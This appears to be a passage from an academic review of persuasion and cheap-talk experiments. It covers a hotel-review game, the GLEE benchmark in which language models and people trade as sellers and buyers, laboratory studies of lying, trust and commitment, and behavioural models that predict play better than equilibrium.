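| What the expert saw | What the traveller saw | Experts choosing a score above 8 for hotels 2 and 3 | Travellers taking hotels with scores below 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reviews and scores | one review | close to 85% | often for scores of 7 to 8, seldom for lower ones |
| scores only | one score | less often than with texts | more often than with texts |
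| reviews and scores | one score | about 85% | more often than with texts |
| reviews and scores | one review and its score | about 85% | less often than with a score alone |

Experts who read the reviews but could send only a number exaggerated about as much as those who sent texts, so the difference in the experts' behavior seems to come from what they had read. Apel and colleagues take the results of these conditions as support for their view that language brings play closer to the equilibrium. The results loosely support that view, but they count against the idea that experts exaggerate more because words are vaguer than numbers.

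The evidence on travellers is better. In both conditions where travellers saw only a number, they took too many hotels with low scores, and adding the text reduced this. Raifer and colleagues describe a set of 493 games in which experts read the reviews and sent only a score, 392 of which used the first list of hotels. A comparison with that group would be much more precise than one with 60 pairs.

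The published tests compare 408 travellers with 60, which is about as precise as comparing two groups of 105. The differences are modest, at 0.37 and 0.31 of a standard deviation. The two groups may also differ in attentiveness, and careless players are the most likely to accept a 6.3. Apel and colleagues screened the text group by asking travellers which reviews they had read, but that question could not work in the same form where there were no reviews.

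For scores above 8, full pooling predicts that travellers accept every hotel, so whichever group accepted more often was closer to the equilibrium. A difference therefore supports the claim only if the text group accepted more often than the group that saw bare scores. In their written account, Apel and colleagues give the direction of the difference only for low scores.

Their comparison also uses only one equilibrium. An expert who sends scores above 8 for hotels 2 and 3 fits full pooling, but he may also fit an equilibrium in which the traveller insists on a 10 and refuses both hotels whatever he sends. Accepting a score below 8 is not always a mistake either. In one equilibrium, the expert presents hotel 8 with its 7.9 and hotel 2 with its 9.2, and still sells nine hotels. A traveller who sees the 7.9 then knows that she is being offered hotel 8, which averages 9.19, and should accept.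 But she never accepts a 6.3 in equilibrium, because the expert could then use it to sell hotel 1, which no equilibrium allows.

The test on the expert's side is also loose, because it counts any score above 8 as a success. An expert who followed full pooling exactly would also hold back the best reviews of some strong hotels, to make the reviews of weak hotels more credible.

The text group matched the general pattern of full pooling better than its exact numbers. Travellers were more willing to accept as the score behind the review rose, and most experts exaggerated about the weak hotels. But acceptance rose gradually, whereas the equilibrium predicts a sudden jump at 8. Reviews with scores between 7 and 8 sold well, and about two in ten of the sales that the equilibrium predicts never happened. Apel and colleagues write that both sides "follow the equilibrium when verbal communication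 is used". Raifer and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, write that the players "do not follow it in practice". If following an equilibrium means matching its numbers, Raifer and colleagues' description is closer to the data.

### People against a language model in GLEE

Shapira and colleagues study a persuasion game in which the seller writes his own messages and can lie. In their GLEE benchmark, the game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, the seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends a message, then the buyer decides whether to buy and learns the true quality. Shapira and colleagues vary the share of good products (1/3, 1/2 or 0.8), the value of a good product and the amount of money involved. In some settings, the seller does not know how much the buyer values a good product. The seller's messages are either free text or just yes or no, and the buyer either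 stays for all 20 rounds or is replaced after each one.

Thirteen language models released in 2024 or 2025, all since overtaken by newer ones, played about 13,500 of these games with each other. People played at least 450 games across 57 settings, most of which had 5 to 30 games. Their opponent was always Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024. They played as sellers or as buyers who stayed for the whole game. Nobody played a short-run buyer, because Shapira and colleagues did not want to spend their budget on people who would make only one decision. The researchers paid players $6 an hour plus a bonus that averaged about the same, and they increased the bonus when the game involved larger sums of money.

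People did better than every model in both roles. Shapira and colleagues report that people gained 20.5 as sellers (margin of error 4.1) and 54.8 as buyers (margin of error 8.9). The best model gained 6.3 as a seller and 28.3 as a buyer.

These gains come from a linear regression that Shapira and colleagues used to estimate how much each feature of the game and each player adds to earnings, so they are not average earnings. A player's gain is the difference from a reference player in the same role, after allowing for the settings in which they played. The reference is again Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose gain is 0 by definition. If a seller's earnings are measured as the percentage of rounds that end in a sale, a gain of 20.5 means about four more sales in 20 rounds than Gemini 1.5 Flash would have made.

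The buyers' figure suggests that the reference model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, may be a weak buyer. Suppose the gain is the buyer's profit per round as a percentage of the price. Averaged over GLEE's 15 combinations of prior and value, a buyer who ignored every message and bought only when the prior justified it would earn about 40, and one who always knew the quality would earn about 70. People's lead of 54.8 over Gemini is larger than the gap between these two buyers, so unless the regression misses something, Gemini did worse than the buyer who ignored every message.

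The regression could well leave out the effects of particular pairings. It adds the same amount for a given player whatever the opponent, but Shapira and colleagues also find that a model's results depend strongly on which model it faces. People faced only one model, so their lead may include skill at dealing with that particular model, and people paired with people might earn much less.

High gains in both roles also have more than one explanation. Selling a bad product moves money from the buyer to the seller, while selling a good one benefits both. Human sellers may have earned more because they were honest and won the model's trust, or because they fooled it more skilfully, and we can't tell which from their gains alone.

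The gains also do not test equilibrium. A test would have to look at sales separately in settings where theory predicts opposite outcomes. In six of the 15 combinations of prior and value, a buyer who learns nothing should refuse every product. In another six she should buy every product, and in the remaining three she is indifferent. An average over all 15 cannot show whether sales were near zero in the first group and near 100 per cent in the second.

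### Free text and a more direct test

Two other measures in GLEE are closer to the theory. Shapira and colleagues define *efficiency* as the share of good products that sell, and *fairness* as the share of bad products that do not. In the running example, efficiency is 100 per cent and fairness is 50 per cent under the seller's best binding rule. Both are 100 per cent if the seller is honest and the buyer believes the messages. If the buyer refuses everything, efficiency is 0 and fairness is 100 per cent.

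Shapira and colleagues compare each type of market with the one that scored highest on both measures, in which the buyer stays, the seller knows the buyer's valuation and messages are a plain yes or no. The effect of letting the seller write freely is the difference between the results for free text and those for plain messages.

| Buyer | Does the seller know her valuation? | Effect of free text on efficiency (percentage points) | Effect of free text on fairness (percentage points) |
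|---|---|---|---|
| stays 20 rounds | yes | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| stays 20 rounds | no | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| replaced each round | yes | −19.0 | −22.0 |
| replaced each round | no | −11.5 | −15.6 |

With free text, buyers missed more good products and bought more bad ones, so the messages were a worse guide to quality. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when a message can be checked against the truth, a seller can build trust by being consistent, and free text only adds noise. Nearly all of these games were between models, so the result applies more to the models of 2024 and 2025 than to people. The result doesn't contradict the hotel experiment, where the texts were real reviews that the expert could not alter.

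Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, ran an experiment that separates a seller's words from his honesty. They entered a public GLEE competition in August 2026, where their automatic sellers played with a changing pool of other agents and people. The sellers recommended every good product. In each game, the computer randomly set the share of bad products they also recommended to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The experiment covered 7,391 games, and Galat and Rizoiu fixed their analysis plan before seeing the results.

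They first looked at settings where the buyer's valuation was known and the prior was high enough to justify buying everything. A rational buyer should then accept every recommendation, even from a seller who recommends everything. Honest sellers sold 61 per cent of their products, while sellers who recommended everything sold 81 per cent. This gain was 52 per cent of what the theory predicts.

When the prior was too low to justify buying without further information, a rational buyer should stop buying from a seller who recommends everything. Sales fell by only 7 percentage points compared with honest selling. As in the hotel game, buyers responded in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted.

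Buyers facing a seller who recommended everything bought 78 per cent of the time in the first round but 46 per cent by the sixth, the same as with honest sellers. A buyer who expected the seller's strategy from the start, as equilibrium assumes, would have no reason to change her mind. Buyers in the competition seem to have learned from disappointing results.

The wording made little difference when the seller's honesty stayed fixed. A bare "Yes." or "No." sold as well as a standard sentence, and persuasive rhetoric sold slightly less well, though that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that free text did harm in Shapira and colleagues' games because it changed how sellers used their messages. But the two experiments used different players, and Galat and Rizoiu do not report people's purchases separately from agents'.

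### Two percentages as a record

GLEE's short-run buyers see only two percentages from the earlier rounds, one for purchases and one for bad purchases. Shapira and colleagues chose this summary because models have limited memory and people have limited patience. They cite Best and Quigley, who prove that a coarse summary can let a seller persuade short-run buyers without damaging breakdowns of trust. But that result also requires the summary to have other features, and GLEE's two percentages lack several of them.

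The percentages don't include the seller's messages. Suppose a record shows, after 12 rounds, purchases in half of them and bad purchases in a sixth. This could come from a seller who called four good products and two bad ones "high" to buyers who believed him, or equally from an honest seller whose buyers twice ignored his warnings and bought bad products. If buyers always followed his advice, the record would show how often his recommendations were right, but a new buyer can't check whether they did.

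The seller's record also doesn't show the quality of products that buyers refused. If buyers stop buying, the seller cannot improve his record by telling the truth about bad products, because an honest warning and a lie that nobody believed look the same in it. The review aggregator avoids this problem because its bad rating lasts for a fixed time, after which the seller starts over.

The buyer in GLEE can also see how much a lie would damage the seller's record. After ten purchases without a bad one, a lie would barely damage it, and a buyer who understood this would distrust the seller then. Best and Quigley's rating is credible because it hides the count of bad reviews and the date of the next test. GLEE shows every buyer the count and sets no fixed limit at which buyers should stop trusting the seller.

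Twenty rounds are too few for averages to become reliable. In the running example, a seller who lies about half of his bad products to buyers who trust him will have sold an average of 3.3 bad ones after ten rounds, and one who lies about all of them will have sold 6.7. Each figure typically varies by about 1.5 through chance, so a buyer in round 11 can easily mistake one seller for the other. As the game nears its end, the seller also has too few later sales left to lose. Poor sales to GLEE's short-run buyers would therefore not count against Best and Quigley's theorem, and good sales would need another explanation, such as buyers trusting more than they would in equilibrium.

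## Laboratory experiments on lying, trust and commitment

Long before GLEE, economists found receivers who trusted too much in simpler games between human players. Few of those games limit the receiver to accepting or rejecting, so their results only partly apply to the running example. But the games separate factors that the hotel game mixes together, such as a sender's reluctance to lie and his concern for later rounds.

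### One round of talk

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on 92 people, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles.

1. The computer drew a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, all equally likely) and showed it to the sender.
2. The sender sent the receiver one of these numbers. He could also name a set of them and let the computer pick one at random.
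3. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9.

The receiver earned most, 110 points, if her choice matched the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Both knew the payoffs and the bias. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

With a bias of 0.5, honesty is an equilibrium. With a bias of 1.2, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the number is at most 3 or at least 5, and the receiver then chooses 2 or 7. A sender who saw a 3 would like her to choose 4.2, which is closer to 2 than to 7, so he has no reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 2, he can credibly reveal only whether the number is 1. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver should choose 5 whatever she hears.

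Cai and Wang used three correlations to measure communication. The table shows the predicted value of each in the most informative equilibrium and the value observed over 1,110 rounds of play.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message (predicted, observed) | Message and receiver's choice (predicted, observed) | Secret number and receiver's choice (predicted, observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
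| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium, a pattern economists call *overcommunication*. At a bias of 1.2, the receivers' extra trust could be due to chance.

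Overcommunication did not generally lead to better decisions. Except at the largest bias, receivers' choices tracked the secret number less closely than in equilibrium, partly because many pairs were mismatched. Some senders told the truth and others exaggerated, while some receivers took messages at face value and others subtracted the bias.

At a bias of 4, a receiver who always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points, whatever the senders did. The receivers in the experiment averaged 65.8, so they lost about 6 points a round by listening to the senders. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

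The messages would still have been useful to a receiver who discounted them correctly. When senders with a bias of 4 sent a 5, the secret number averaged 3.25. It was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in only 29 per cent. Choosing 5 after that message earned about 70 points on average, while choosing 3 would have earned about 80.

Cai and Wang found no clear trend towards equilibrium over a session of 31 rounds, so practice did not remove the overcommunication. It was about the same in their sessions where the sender received only a noisy signal of the secret number, so receivers were probably not just deferring to an expert.

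This game differs from the accept-or-reject game because a sender who sees a 1 wants the receiver to choose 5, not 9. Even at the largest bias, the sender's interests are less opposed to the receiver's than the seller's are to the customer's. In 1999, according to Fréchette and colleagues, Forsythe and colleagues used a market closer to the running example. Theory predicted no trade in that market, with or without messages, but messages increased trade, partly because buyers believed them too readily.

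Senders in most such experiments can send only a number. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* notes that experimenters have generally copied the theory's narrow set of messages, which lacks the richness of ordinary language. The amount of overcommunication might therefore depend on the form of the messages, as the quality of play did in GLEE.

Behavior might also depend on how experimenters ask for decisions. They can ask a sender for a message after he sees the state, or ask him beforehand which message he would send in each state. Minozzi and Woon (2018) compared the two methods in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* because they suspected senders overcommunicate when they fail to think through what else they could have said. A later experiment on lasting partnerships happened to include a similar comparison, and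 the method made little difference there.

### Partners who stay together

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people were mostly no more honest with a partner they would meet again than with a stranger, to whom they may already reveal too much.

In their game the state is good or bad with equal probability. The sender sees it and recommends investing or not investing. The receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all.

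| Receiver's choice | Sender earns | Receiver earns, good state | Receiver earns, bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| invests fully | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| invests partly | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| does not invest | $0 | $0 | $3 |

The players saw neutral labels (left, middle and right) instead of words about investment. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner, so a partnership lasted four rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Each person played 20 partnerships in the same role, with a new partner each time. The main treatments had 460 partnerships each, or about 46 people.

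The middle option is the main difference from accept-or-reject. The receiver should invest fully only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the state is good, and not at all if she is at most one-third sure. At the prior of 1/2 she invests partly, so a sender whom nobody believes still earns $1 a round, whereas the seller in the running example earns nothing. This weakens the threat of disbelief.

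Suppose a lie is followed by babbling for the rest of the partnership. An honest sender averages $1.50 a round if the receiver always takes her own best option. When the state is bad, a lie earns him $3 immediately but costs him 50 cents in each later round. Since the partnership lasts three more rounds on average, he expects to lose only $1.50 later, so he lies.

The receiver can make honesty worthwhile by investing partly when the sender admits that the state is bad. The sender then averages $2, and a lie would gain him $2 but cost him an expected $3. The receiver also has reason to keep investing, because refusing would earn her $1 more now but cost her an expected $1.50 later. Wilson and Vespa call the payment an *information rent*. The customer's occasional purchase of a product she knows is bad works the same way.

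| Arrangement | Sender's average | Receiver's average | Lowest chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbling | $1.00 | $2.00 | any |
| honest sender, receiver pays nothing | $1.50 | $3.00 | 86% |
| honest sender, receiver invests partly in the bad state | $2.00 | $2.50 | 67% |

The two honest arrangements create the same total, $4.50 a round, so the payment only moves money from receiver to sender.

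Patience alone would not be enough to sustain the no-payment arrangement. The test in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* also applies to this game, because the receiver has a different best action in each state. Following the same steps as in the running example, she must get less than $2.70 a round, however likely the partnership is to continue, and the sender must get more than $1.80. The deal in the last row meets both limits, but it would survive renegotiation only if the players replaced the threat of babbling with a punishment that the receiver would not want to call off.

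Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tabulate the results by treatment for the last eight partnerships, when players knew the game well.

| Treatment | Senders who admit a bad state | Receivers who invest fully when told to invest | Good states that end in full investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| same partner, no other communication | 26% | 25% | 28% |
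| receiver also learns what the sender would have said in the other state | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| receiver can send money | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| partners can chat before they start | 80% | 83% | 86% |

In the basic treatment, players came close to babbling. An "invest" message was right 57 per cent of the time, short of the two-thirds needed for full investment, and 69 per cent of receivers responded by investing partially. In another treatment, players met a different partner every round, which made it much harder to punish a lie, but average behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from behaviour with a lasting partner.

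People did respond to what their partner had done. In the last eight partnerships, a cooperative previous round reduced the chance that a sender lied about a bad state by about 20 percentage points if the partner was the same person, and had almost no effect if the partner was new. Lasting partnerships also removed the penalty for honesty. Among senders who saw a bad state in the first round, those who lied to a new partner went on to earn much more in total than those who told the truth. With a lasting partner the totals were about equal, so senders still had no strong reason to start being honest.

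One possible explanation is that an honest sender has trouble showing that he is honest. He and a liar both say "invest" in a good state, so receivers can't tell them apart until there is a bad state. The treatment in the second row of the table removed this difficulty by having senders choose a message for each state in advance and showing the receiver both messages at the end of each round. Honesty rose by 6 percentage points, and the rise in full investment was not statistically significant.

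Agreeing to exchange honesty for partial investment helped. In the chat treatment, partners could send each other non-binding messages before each of the last eight partnerships. Two assistants independently classified 180 conversations by whether the players mentioned this deal. They agreed on 175, and 77 per cent of conversations did mention it. Only about 7 per cent mentioned honesty without partial investment. One sender promised to report the truth every time and begged the receiver to choose the middle option when the news was bad.

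Only about 7 per cent of the players' conversations that mentioned the deal also mentioned a punishment for breaking it. In theory the threat of punishment keeps players to the deal, but these players evidently took the threat for granted or relied on goodwill.

Some pairs agreed instead that the receiver would invest fully in every second bad state, so that each player averaged $2.25. This is the only equal division of the $4.50, but the threat of babbling is not enough to make a self-interested receiver keep to it. When it is her turn to lose, keeping her word costs her $3 immediately, while continuing the partnership is worth only about $1.30 more to her than babbling.

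### Why the departures run in opposite directions

Cai and Wang's players revealed too much information, while Wilson and Vespa's partners revealed too little. Part of this contrast comes from the benchmarks used. At the largest bias in Cai and Wang's game, the only equilibrium is babbling, so players can only reveal more than predicted. In the partnership game, honesty is also possible in equilibrium, so players compared with the best equilibrium can only reveal less.

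Partners deviated from babbling in the same direction as strangers. They admitted a bad state 26 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the time in the first round of a partnership. Both figures would have been zero under the selfish strategy of always recommending investment.

The partners' honesty was still limited, and the payoffs may explain why it didn't last. A sender who admits a bad state gets $1 if the receiver rewards him by investing anyway, and nothing if she follows her short-term interest and doesn't invest. In the basic treatment, 56 per cent of receivers who heard "don't invest" did not invest. Many honest senders therefore got nothing, and they could not tell whether their partners were greedy or had never thought of rewarding them. This problem does not arise in a single round, because there is no later cooperation to bargain over.

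A lasting partnership gives people a reason to be honest but also something to disagree about. If each waits for the other to show good faith on the right terms, both can end up with less than the theory allows. When the receiver could send money but the players could not chat, honesty rose to 57 per cent, about halfway between the basic treatment and the chat treatment. Being able to send money helped, but it did not settle how much to send or who should go first.

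Senders could also lie in different ways in the two games. Cai and Wang's senders could shade the truth by a few points, which may feel more acceptable than a flat falsehood or may make mistakes easier, whereas Wilson and Vespa's senders could only tell the truth or reverse it. The difference in results may therefore be partly due to the messages as well as the length of the relationship, and neither experiment varied both.

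The running example, like the partnership game, has two states and two messages, but its seller earns nothing when the buyer doesn't believe him. Honesty by the seller is an equilibrium without payment if δ is at least 3/4, the chance of another round in Wilson and Vespa's experiment. Partners playing the running example would therefore not need to agree on an information rent, though they might still argue about one.

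### Building trust in order to break it

Wilson and Vespa's receivers knew what the sender wanted. Sobel's theory of credibility concerns a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) based a 20-period game on this theory in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*.

In each period the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender reports a 0 or a 1, and the receiver picks any number between 0 and 1. The closer her number is to the state, the more she earns and the less a human sender earns. She then learns the state. With probability 1/5 the sender is a computer that always tells the truth. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

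A human sender thus has a reason to tell the truth for four periods, so that the receiver takes him for the computer, and then to lie in the fifth. Ettinger and Jehiel call this the *deceptive tactic*. It cannot be too common in equilibrium. If most human senders used it, receivers would trust early messages, so a sender would give up more by being honest in the first four periods. Receivers would also distrust a sender in the fifth period even if he had told the truth until then.

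The game has a unique sequential equilibrium, a slightly stricter relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In it, a human sender who has not yet lied does so with probability 0.48 in the first period, 0.46 in the second, 0.39 in the third and 0.20 in the fourth, and then always lies in the fifth. He therefore completes the deceptive tactic with probability

0.52 × 0.54 × 0.61 × 0.80 ≈ 0.14.

The experiment ran in Paris between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, most of them students. In the main version, eight human senders and two computers faced ten receivers, and everybody played the 20-period game five times with changing partners. Receivers were told that human senders lied about half the time, but not what those senders earned. The software kept the rate near half by giving each human sender a fixed allowance of 9, 10 or 11 lies.

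Human senders used the deceptive tactic 28 per cent of the time, twice as often as predicted. Over the first five periods, they earned 361 points with it, compared with 292 when they told their first lie earlier. In equilibrium, both approaches should earn the same number of points, since otherwise senders would all choose the better one.

The receivers were too suspicious in the early periods and too trusting in the fifth, which mattered most. The distance between the message and the receiver's choice measures her distrust, where 0 means complete trust and 0.5 means that she ignores the message. As long as she had seen no lie, this distance should have fallen to 0.08 in the fourth period and jumped to 0.35 in the fifth. Instead, it fell gradually from 0.33 in the first period to about 0.29 in the fifth.

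Receivers should have been even more careful with the senders they faced than the equilibrium requires. In the 500 plays of the main version, 100 senders were computers and roughly 110 were people who told the truth four times and then lied. After four true messages, the fifth was about as likely to be false as true, so the best response was to ignore it.

After catching a lie, receivers reacted much as the theory predicts. Their average distance was 0.475, close to what it would be if they ignored the sender. Even after 15 or more true messages, when the sender was almost certainly a computer, the average distance never fell below 0.06.

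The average combines two kinds of receiver. Of those who had seen four true messages, 57 per cent never lowered their trust from one period to the next, including in the fifth. Another 24 per cent grew more trusting for four periods and then became more cautious. The cautious group earned 695 points over the first five periods and the trusting group 615. Receivers would follow the trusting pattern if they mistakenly believed that human senders lied at random half the time. Each true message would then double the odds that the sender was a computer, and four of them would raise the probability from 20 to 80 per cent. After that, the receiver would expect a lie only one time in ten.

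Ettinger and Jehiel also changed the rules to see whether behaviour moved as the equilibrium predicts.

| Version | Deceptive tactic, predicted | Deceptive tactic, observed |
|---|---|---|
| one sender in five is a computer, fifth period counts 5 times | 14% | 28% |
| one sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| fifth period counts 10 times | 18% | 19% |
| receivers know what human senders earn | 14% | 19% |

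The prediction is nearly right in the third row, but the tactic was less common there than in the main version, when raising the stakes should have made it more common. The last row is the fairest test because its receivers knew the payoffs, and equilibrium assumes that receivers know the senders' motives. The tactic clearly earned more than the alternatives in the first two plays, but in the last three the difference was no longer significant. With experience, these receivers seem to have learned to expect the tactic.

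The game differs from the running example in two ways. First, the sender wants the receiver to be wrong, whereas the seller is content when a customer buys a good product. Second, any message in the game can be a lie, so every true message is evidence of honesty, whereas the seller gives such evidence only when he admits that a product is bad and loses a sale. Trust should therefore build more slowly in the running example than it did in Paris, and the seller should have to give up more to earn it.

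### Senders who can bind themselves

The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, published in 2022, is much closer to an accept-or-reject game. It has two states and two actions, and the sender always wants the same action, which the receiver would reject based on the prior alone. The sender can privately revise the rule he has announced, but the announced rule still applies with probability ρ. The treatments vary ρ and whether the sender can lie or only withhold evidence.

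They measure how much a sender's rule reveals by the correlation between the state and the action a Bayesian receiver would take. In the running example, the seller's best binding rule scores 1/2, because the customer buys every good product and half of the bad ones. Without commitment, the score is 0 if the seller can say anything, true or false. It is 1 if he can withhold evidence but not fake it, because a seller with a good product proves it and the customer takes silence as bad news. More commitment should therefore make unverifiable messages more informative and evidence less informative, until both score 1/2 at full commitment.

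Both movements appeared in the experiment. When senders could lie, they revealed much more in the announced rule than in the revision. When they could only withhold evidence, they revealed more in the revision. Receivers paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to apply. People therefore understood the purpose of commitment, at least roughly, even though choosing a probability for every message is an abstract task.

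The amounts were off, and in a pattern.

| | Free messages | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Low commitment | senders reveal too much | senders reveal too little |
| High commitment | senders reveal too little | senders reveal too much |

The top row agrees with earlier work. Cai and Wang found the same excess in cheap talk. In a 2020 study of disclosure by Jin and colleagues, receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders stayed silent more often than they should have.

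The bottom row is new, and it rules out some simple explanations. If senders merely disliked lying, they would also reveal too much with free messages at high commitment, but they revealed too little. Fréchette and colleagues suggest instead that some senders act under commitment as if they had none. Such a sender always says "high" when he can lie, which makes his message worthless, and discloses everything when he can only withhold information.

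In theory, evidence and unverifiable messages are equivalent when senders can fully commit, but in the laboratory receivers learned more from evidence. A regulator could argue from this that product claims should be checkable even where sellers can commit to a rule. The argument holds only if sellers depart from the theory in the same way, and firms that design their disclosure policies with professional help might not.

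In other experiments on commitment, senders had an easier task and came closer to the theory. In a 2017 experiment by Nguyen, described by Fréchette and colleagues, senders picked from a short list of ready-made rules. Many chose the best rule given how receivers behaved, which revealed only part of the truth. A 2019 experiment by Aristidou and colleagues built some of the equilibrium into the task, and senders' average strategies were close to equilibrium. Senders also extracted more from receivers by designing information than by offering money. The gap between theory and behavior that Fréchette and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the difficulty of constructing a rule from scratch.

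### Claims with one card of evidence

In the hotel game the sender shows one true review and cannot say anything else. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied a game in which the sender can also make claims. They based it on Glazer and Rubinstein's models of persuasion, and the receiver can only accept or reject.

The sender gets two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and all 81 combinations are equally likely. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11, which happens in 36 of the 81 cases. He reports both cards to the receiver, truthfully or not, and she then sees one. In one treatment he chooses which card she sees, and in the other she does. He earns 1 if she accepts, and she earns 1 if she accepts a good hand or rejects a bad one. Her acceptance threshold is therefore 1/2, and with a prior of 44 per cent she would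 reject if she learned nothing.

When the sender chooses which card to show, the natural strategy is to show the higher one. The receiver can then work out how likely the hand is to be good.

| Higher card | Possible hands | Good hands | Chance that the hand is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 15 | 88% |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| 6 | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 5 or lower | 25 | 0 | 0% |

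She should accept a 7 or more. She then accepts 45 hands, 12 of which are bad, and wrongly rejects three good ones. Her decision is right in 66 of 81 cases (81 per cent), compared with 56 per cent if she rejected everything. The sender gains too, because his chance of acceptance rises from zero to 56 per cent. His claims give her no further information in this equilibrium, since any sender with a 7 can claim to have a good hand.

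Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the receiver can do no better, and that she can do equally well when she picks the card herself. Suppose that in the second case she checks the higher claim and accepts if it is true and at least 7. A sender with a 7 and a 1 can claim a 7 and a 4, which is just enough for a good hand. If every sender with a 7 and a lower card of 1, 2 or 3 made this claim, only a quarter of those claiming a 7 and a 4 would have a good hand, and she should reject them. The equilibrium survives only if the exaggerating senders vary their false claims, for example by claiming a 6 when the lower card is a 3. They have no particular reason to do so, because every successful lie gives them the same payoff.

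Burdea and colleagues therefore expected behaviour to be closer to the prediction when the sender chose the card, and it was. Senders almost always showed their best card. But receivers did not respond to it as well as they could have, and they earned significantly less than predicted. When receivers chose the card, both sides departed from the prediction more often, but some departures helped the receivers, and they earned about the same in both treatments.

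The receivers' best strategy against the senders they met was close to Glazer and Rubinstein's in both treatments. A receiver who checked the stronger claim, or who demanded a 7, would have done nearly as well as possible without modelling the sender's lies in any detail. Receivers had difficulty holding to the right standard, and travellers in the hotel game also lacked a firm cut-off.

The equal earnings also suggest that a receiver loses little by letting the sender choose what to prove. Burdea and colleagues think this may be one reason auditions, job interviews and exams often let the candidate pick the piece, the skill or the subject.

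## Models that predict human play better than equilibrium

An equilibrium prediction assumes that players care only about the stated payoffs, that they always choose what pays best given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about each other are correct. The laboratory results cast doubt on all three assumptions. Some senders admitted bad news even though doing so cost them money, receivers had no firm cut-off, and many receivers trusted a sender in the round when they should have stopped. Economists have responded with models that relax one assumption and keep the others. Computer scientists have instead trained models on people's choices, assuming little about why people make them.

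### Relaxing one assumption at a time

In a single round of the running example, equilibrium predicts no sales under cheap talk.

Suppose a lie costs each seller an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where 1 is his profit on a sale. If customers always bought after "high", every seller with a bad good would lie, and customers would do better to decline. If they never bought, nobody would lie, and they would do better to buy. In equilibrium, customers buy half the time after "high", and half of the sellers with bad goods say "high", which leaves the customer's belief that the good is high quality at exactly 1/2. With this cost of lying, one good in three sells.

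Models of limited reasoning drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other and assume instead that people think only a few steps ahead. A naive seller tells the truth, and a naive customer believes him. A seller who thinks one step ahead expects to be believed, so he always says "high". A customer who thinks one step further anticipates this and declines. Suppose a third of sellers and half of customers are naive, and the rest reason in these ways. Then 39 per cent of goods sell, and the naive customers lose 1/9 a round on average, because only 43 per cent of the goods they buy are good.

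Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium*, from 1995, drops the assumption that players always choose their best option. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they allow for one another's errors. Suppose the odds of choosing an option rise by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra 1/3 it pays. A customer who would lose 1/3 on average by buying then buys 27 per cent of the time. A sale is worth the same to the seller whatever the quality, so he errs equally often with good and bad products, and his messages still carry no information.

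Coarse reasoning matters when behaviour varies over time. Suppose the seller is honest with his first 15 customers and says "high" to the last five regardless of quality. On average he calls a quarter of his bad goods "high". A customer who knows this average, but not that the seller's honesty changes, believes every "high" with probability 2/3 and buys. For the last five customers the correct probability is only 1/3, so they lose 1/3 each on average.

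In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025), the seller commits to a rule for recommending products, but customers come to suspect that his messages carry no information about quality. His best rule recommends every good product and half of the bad ones. Customers start by believing he follows it, but they also consider a rival theory, that he recommends products two-thirds of the time regardless of quality. Both theories predict the same number of recommendations, so customers can tell them apart only by the quality of what they buy. Half of the recommended products turn out bad under the announced rule, and two-thirds under the rival theory. Each bad purchase therefore multiplies the *Bayes factor*, which measures the evidence for the rival theory, by 4/3, and each good one multiplies it by 2/3. Customers switch to the rival theory when the Bayes factor passes a threshold.

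With a threshold of 2, three bad purchases at the start are enough to make customers switch, and the chance that they ever switch is about 43 per cent. Once they switch, they buy nothing, so they see no new evidence and never return. A very patient seller averages 0.38 a round, more than the 1/3 he would get by always being honest. With a threshold of 1.5, the chance of switching is about 58 per cent and his average drops to 0.28, so he does better by being honest. An honest seller never loses his customers, because his recommendations never disappoint them.

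Ko proves more generally that full disclosure can beat the best one-round rule when customers switch easily enough. The problem disappears if customers also learn the quality of the goods they declined, because they then keep getting evidence and eventually settle on the true rule. It also does not arise for a sender who wants the receiver to choose an action that reveals nothing, such as an adviser who wants a client to stay out of a market.

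### Data that would tell the models apart

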